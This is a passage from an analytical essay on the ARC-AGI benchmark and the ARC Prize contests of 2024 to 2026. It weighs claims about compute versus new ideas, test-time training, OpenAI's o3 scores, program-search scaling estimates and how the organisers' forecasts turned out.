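Chollet and Knoop take the near-tie between the two leaderboards, despite the thousandfold difference in computing, as evidence that ideas matter more than computing power. But the leading systems used different methods and faced different tasks, and no system appears in both of the December tables. Isolating the effect of computing power would require running one program on the same tasks under both computing limits.

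Experiments within single methods come closer to that, but their results differ. Greenblatt's method gained 3 points per doubling, so a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, would add about 30 points if the trend held. The ARChitects' wider search took more than six times as long and gained 0.2 points. So computing power can matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on how the program uses it.

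The best defence of Chollet and Knoop's view is that Greenblatt's method becomes inefficient at higher scores. Knoop estimated in the October talk that reaching 85% this way would take more than 100 million programs per task. That is about right. Greenblatt scored 37% with some 5,000 programs per task, without repairs. At three points per doubling, the remaining 48 points would take 16 doublings, or roughly 330 million programs.

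A comparison of test-time budgets is also a poor guide to how much computing the results needed in total. MindsAI, for example, started from LongT5, a language model that Google had already trained, and trained it further on processors that Google lent the team.

Later work suggests that progress on ARC may not have needed much computing power. Hu (2026), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, trained a standard image-recognition network from scratch on ARC data alone and reached 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1 with test-time training. mvakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes a small transformer trained for an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. These results support Chollet and Knoop's view on computing power. They give less support to the idea of a break with earlier deep learning, because both systems are conventional neural networks and mvakde set out to use only current deep-learning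 methods.

### Cole and Osman's contrary reading

In the title of their paper, *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, Cole and Osman defend deep learning against this sort of criticism. They define deep learning as an untrained network combined with the optimizer that adjusts its weights. A trained model is only what the two produce. On this definition, testing a frozen model leaves out the optimizer, which test-time training restores.

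Cole and Osman also think that the puzzles are mostly a matter of perception. In one of their examples, the answer is the colour of the line that crosses no other, but a solver may mistake it early on for the colour of the thinnest line and then keep missing the evidence against that reading. Training on the task lets the model reinterpret the grids from scratch. In their first trials, having the model write code, as Chollet's preferred approach would suggest, worked less well than having it predict the grid.

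Their scores complicate the argument for both sides. Test-time training added 7 points for the small model and 8 for the large one, but 26 for the base model, the only one trained on all the data. Earlier training on ARC-like tasks seems to have affected the gain much more than model size did. The comparison is imperfect because a large model gets through less training in two hours and there was no base model trained on a tenth of the data. Cole and Osman doubt that training speed explains the whole difference, and conclude that heavy training on ARC puzzles "remains indispensable".

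If they are right, test-time training works best after a lot of practice, and a system that needs so much practice isn't very intelligent by Chollet's definition. Cole and Osman answer that the practice doesn't leak solutions but teaches general habits, such as preferring simple rules and checking a guess against every example. That is plausible, but none of their experiments distinguishes the effect of general habits from that of leaked solutions.

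Much of the disagreement is over what "deep learning" means. Chollet uses "classical deep learning" to mean training a model and then freezing it, while Cole and Osman use "deep learning" to mean the training process. All three agree that freezing the model held scores down. ARC Prize has since moved towards Cole and Osman's usage, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes 2024 as the first year of "strong performance from deep learning based solutions".

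The two sides do disagree about the facts on program search. Chollet said in October that going further would require searching over discrete programs, and that neither intuition nor search would get very far alone. Two and a half weeks later the contest closed with two neural systems in the lead, and as far as their papers show, neither searched for programs at test time. The ARChitects searched through possible output grids instead. This result counts against his forecast of which methods would lead. But both systems finished about 30 points short of the grand prize, so the contest did not refute his claim that deep learning alone wasn't enough to win it.

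## The unclaimed grand prize and what the authors have said since

Chollet, Knoop and their co-authors treat the unclaimed grand prize as a finding. They write that five months of effort for a large prize without a winner is "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". Two weeks after the technical report came out, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 87.5% on the semi-private set. Whether that result contradicts the report's claim depends on what counts as a solution.

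### What counts as a solution

In the broadest sense, a solution is any system that solves 85% of the tasks, whoever owns it and whatever it costs to run. Such a system could hardly have shown up in the contest, because the ban on internet access kept out commercial models, and a large laboratory had little reason to give away its best unreleased model for $600,000. ARC Prize (2024) reports that at least seven well-funded startups had shifted their priorities to the benchmark, and that several large laboratories reportedly had internal projects. All of this work added to the total effort, but the laboratories' projects were the least likely to be entered on Kaggle.

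The inference is much stronger if a solution has to run within the contest's limits. Anyone who had such a program could have won the prize by uploading it, and well over a thousand teams entered. Secrecy doesn't explain the lack of a winner well, because a team could appear on the leaderboard without releasing its code, as MindsAI did.

A third sense also requires the solution to be public. In 2024 this requirement changed the top score by only two points, the gap between MindsAI and the ARChitects. It mattered more to other researchers, who had to wait until June 2025 for Cole and Osman to describe the method behind the top score.

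None of these readings leads directly to the authors' further conclusion that new ideas are needed. A solution may be missing because nobody has yet combined existing ideas. In December 2024 ARC Prize reported that a large ensemble of low-compute Kaggle entries could score 81% on the private set, but it did not explain how the ensemble chose its two guesses. If the figure counts every task that any entry solved, as the 49% figure for 2020 does, no real entry could have matched it. Even so, only about 19% of the tasks would have gone unsolved by every entry. For many of the others, at least one entry had already produced the right grid, but there was no way to recognise it.

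### The 100-million-program estimate

Chollet and his co-authors also estimate that Greenblatt's system would need about 100 million programs per task to reach the 85% target. Knoop had said much the same in October.

The rate of 3 points per doubling follows from two figures in Greenblatt's post, 37% with 5,000 programs and a guess of 50% with 100,000, which is 13 points in 4.3 doublings. At that rate, the number needed for 85% depends on the starting point:

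| Starting score | Programs per task | Doublings to 85% | Programs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37%, no repairs | 5,000 | 16 | 330 million |
| 43%, semi-private set | 8,000 (assumed) | 14 | 130 million |
| 48%, repairs and two guesses | 8,000 | 12.3 | 41 million |
| 50%, repairs and three guesses | 8,000 | 11.7 | 26 million |

So 100 million is a reasonable middle figure, but it depends heavily on the rate. From the first starting point, 4 points per doubling would require 20 million programs, and 2 points would require 84 billion. Greenblatt worked with only 100 tasks, too few to estimate the rate that precisely. The trend could also flatten well before 85%, since more samples don't help much when GPT-4o keeps misreading a grid.

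The estimate does show that the method was hopeless under contest conditions. Even the four newer L4 processors in the 2026 contest fell far short of what it needed. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* puts the output of Qwen3.8-27B, a downloadable reasoning model, at about 490 tokens (word fragments) per second on that hardware. At that rate, a 12-hour run produces 21 million tokens, or about a fifth of a token for each of 100 million programs, and the run has to cover 240 tasks.

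But the calculation assumes the model stays the same, and better models changed the result. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman reported 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 in September 2025 at $8.42 per task, which is too little to pay for anything like 100 million attempts. He kept the evolutionary search from his 2024 entry but had the model write instructions in plain English instead of Python. Imbue (2026), an AI company, used a language model to revise programs over many rounds and reported 95% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same method multiplied the score of a weaker model, Kimi K2.5, by 2.8.

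This approach was much harder in 2025 with small models that fit on contest hardware. In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis describes how two people spent three months trying to solve ARC-AGI-2 tasks this way and ended with a score of 1.67% on the semi-private set.

### OpenAI's o3

On 20 December 2024 Chollet published the o3 scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize had tested a preview version at two levels of computing:

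| | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-private evaluation set | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Public evaluation set | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Samples per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens, semi-private set | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Time per task, semi-private set | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Cost per task, semi-private set | $26 | $4,560 |

The costs are estimates, and ARC Prize has revised them as OpenAI's prices changed. Berman claimed that his 2025 system was 25 times as efficient as o3, based on an earlier estimate that o3 cost $200 per task. With the revised estimate of $26, his system is about three times as efficient.

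The higher setting of o3 used about 172 times as much compute as the lower one and scored 11.8 points higher, a gain of 1.6 points per doubling of compute. That is roughly half Greenblatt's rate, though o3 started from a much higher score, where improvement is harder.

o3's score was not eligible for the grand prize. The model ran on the servers of OpenAI, which did not release it for others to run, and one task at the higher setting cost hundreds of times what the contest allowed for a whole entry. The margin over 85% is also less than one standard error on 100 tasks. OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training set, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. Contest entrants trained on the same public tasks, so this gave o3 no advantage over them, but it makes comparisons with general-purpose models less fair.

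o3 contradicted the broadest reading of the authors' claim two weeks after they made it. That reading was probably already false at the time, since OpenAI is unlikely to have built o3 in two weeks. The result doesn't contradict the two narrower readings. The January 2025 revision of the technical report doesn't discuss o3's result, although Chollet had by then written that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated".

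### The dispute over how o3 works

In his post on the results, Chollet wrote that o3 could combine the small programs it had stored into new ones, which earlier language models could not do. In what he called speculation, he suggested that o3 searches among many possible chains of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers, while a second model judges which are promising. He compared this to how DeepMind's AlphaZero searches among possible moves in a board game. If he was right, o3 was close to the guided program search he had called for in October, except that its programs were in English, so the system couldn't run them to check them.

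Researchers who work on such models disagreed. Nat McAleese of OpenAI described o1 as a language model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, and o3 as the product of more such training. Denny Zhou of Google DeepMind argued that these models write their reasoning one token at a time, without searching over alternatives. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, also thought reinforcement learning could explain o3 without a separate search procedure.

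The token counts slightly favour McAleese's account. The system used about 56,000 tokens per sample at both settings, so the higher setting took about 170 times as many samples but did not search any deeper within each one. ARC Prize did not report how the system chose its answers from the 1,024 samples. A simple vote would fit McAleese's description, and a judging model would fit part of Chollet's.

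This disagreement is partly about words. A model that tries a rule in its working, notices that the rule fails on the second demonstration pair and tries another is searching in the ordinary sense, even if it writes only one continuous text. But the disagreement also matters for Chollet's larger argument. If a language model learned to do this through more training, the weakness he had attributed in October to "all deep learning" came from how developers had trained and used their models. His comment that o3 "proves that architecture is everything" would also be wrong, because McAleese was describing a change in training.

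Chollet wrote that o3 relied on chains of thought that human experts had written and labelled. But in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, which it had trained by reinforcement learning without such examples. R1-Zero scored 14% on ARC-AGI-1, close to the 15.8% of its sister model R1, which had learned from labelled examples as well as by reinforcement learning. In an analysis on ARC Prize's *Blog* on 29 January, Knoop concluded that a model can learn to reason without labelled examples in subjects where a computer can check the answers. The results show that human labels were less essential than Chollet had thought, but they don't show how OpenAI trained o3, because o3 scored far higher than both models.

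The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview. In ARC Prize's tests, it scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at its medium setting and about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize concluded that the new benchmark was still far out of reach for reasoning models. In December 2024, Chollet had expected o3 to score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with heavy computing, and the released model scored about a tenth of that limit.

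### Test-time adaptation and refinement loops

In a talk in June 2025, Chollet extended his reading of the contest and of o3 to the whole field, saying that it had moved from simply scaling up pre-training to test-time adaptation. The term covers test-time training, program search and long chains of thought, so he could apply it to o3 without settling how o3 works internally. That year he also shortened his forecast for general AI from about ten years to about five, a large change for a critic of language models but consistent with his view that o3 had removed their main limitation.

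Knoop proposed a different label in December, when ARC Prize called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop". The founders' second technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), defines a refinement loop as a process that repeatedly improves a program for one task using feedback. Berman's system is an obvious example. The definition also covers test-time training, if a network's weights count as a program and its errors on the demonstration pairs count as feedback.

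The label is more specific than "adaptation" because it requires feedback and repetition, so it excludes a system that samples 1,000 answers independently and takes a vote. It still covers most of what worked in 2025, and it would also cover ordinary neural network training if the authors didn't restrict it to single tasks.

The same report argues that commercial reasoning models remain limited by the knowledge their training covered. This was a softer version of Chollet's old objection, as he now accepted that the models could recombine what they knew. The contest's website still displayed "New ideas still needed" alongside "ARC Prize 2025."

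### The contests of 2025 and 2026

The 2025 contest moved to ARC-AGI-2, and the top score fell to 24.03%. Its winners, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of NVIDIA, fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on artificial tasks and used test-time training. The ARChitects came second with 16.5% and MindsAI third with 12.6%, and both also used test-time training. NVIDIA's team found that long chains of thought took too long for the contest's time limits. Running the winning system cost about $0.20 per task.

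A year later the record was 91.25%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, reached this score on the private set and that four teams passed 85%. On 120 tasks the standard error is 2.6 points, so Chen is unlikely to have passed 85% by luck. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls the award the first ARC-AGI grand prize.

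The prize is weaker evidence than the score. In an earlier version of *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, ARC Prize promised the grand prize to the top entry regardless of its score, because 2026 was the benchmark's last year on Kaggle. Only a separate bonus depended on reaching 85%. The four teams shared a $150,000 bonus. They met all three definitions of a solution, since their systems ran offline on contest hardware and ARC Prize required entrants to release their code before receiving a private score.

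Faisal credits only "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation" and doesn't describe the four systems, so the account doesn't show whether they needed new ideas. Other 2026 entries narrow the possibilities somewhat, because neither adding symbolic search to NVIDIA's winning 2025 system nor training a small network well came close to 85%. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program search with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for a tiny fraction of a cent per task. Combined with NVIDIA's system, it reached 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. A 76-million-parameter network trained from scratch scored 35.69%.

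Stronger downloadable models are a likelier factor. The contest hardware could now run Qwen3.8-27B with about 62,000 reasoning tokens per test grid, slightly more than o3 used per sample in 2024. Tufa Labs, which came second on ARC-AGI-2, ran an earlier Qwen model in the parallel contest on ARC-AGI-3, the newer benchmark of interactive games. The team told ARC Prize in July that its gains there came from better base models and letting the model see images, and that hand-built tools made results worse.

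The winners probably needed more than a good model. In ARC Prize's *Results*, Qwen3.8-27B scores 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2. If the winners started from a similar model, they roughly doubled its ARC-AGI-2 score with their own training, search or selection of answers.

### How the forecasts turned out

In the 2024 report, the authors predicted that every frontier AI system would include program synthesis and test-time search within 12 to 24 months. The longer deadline fell in December 2026. By then, models that reason at length before answering had become standard, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each had one that scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2. The forecast came true if, as Chollet holds, a chain of thought counts as a program and writing one counts as search, but it came true only loosely if McAleese and Zhou are right about what happens inside these models. Berman and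 Imbue built explicit program searches in separate software around a model, which suggests that the models did not already do all of that searching themselves.

The authors also expected test-time training to be widely used from 2026. It dominated the 2025 contest, but there is much less evidence of it in commercial products. The refinement loops that Chollet and Knoop found in commercial systems use generated text and surrounding software, and leave the model's weights unchanged. One likely reason is cost, since a provider that trained on every request would have to keep separate weight changes for each one. Long reasoning gives some of the same benefit with a single shared model.

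ARC-AGI-3 has since repeated the situation of December 2024, in which a commercial system scored highly while the grand prize went unclaimed. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%, and according to The Decoder its creators took this to show how far AI remained from human adaptability. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 scored 99.95%, and in November its successor GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%. Those scores depended on software that let the model carry its reasoning from one move to the next, and Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up. The best contest entry, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, and nobody won the $700,000 grand prize.

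The organisers are preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test what they call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas and not just known ones. In his o3 post, Chollet proposed that general AI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. A test of invention may be hard for ordinary people too, in which case a low score would not show, by his standard, that AI still falls short.
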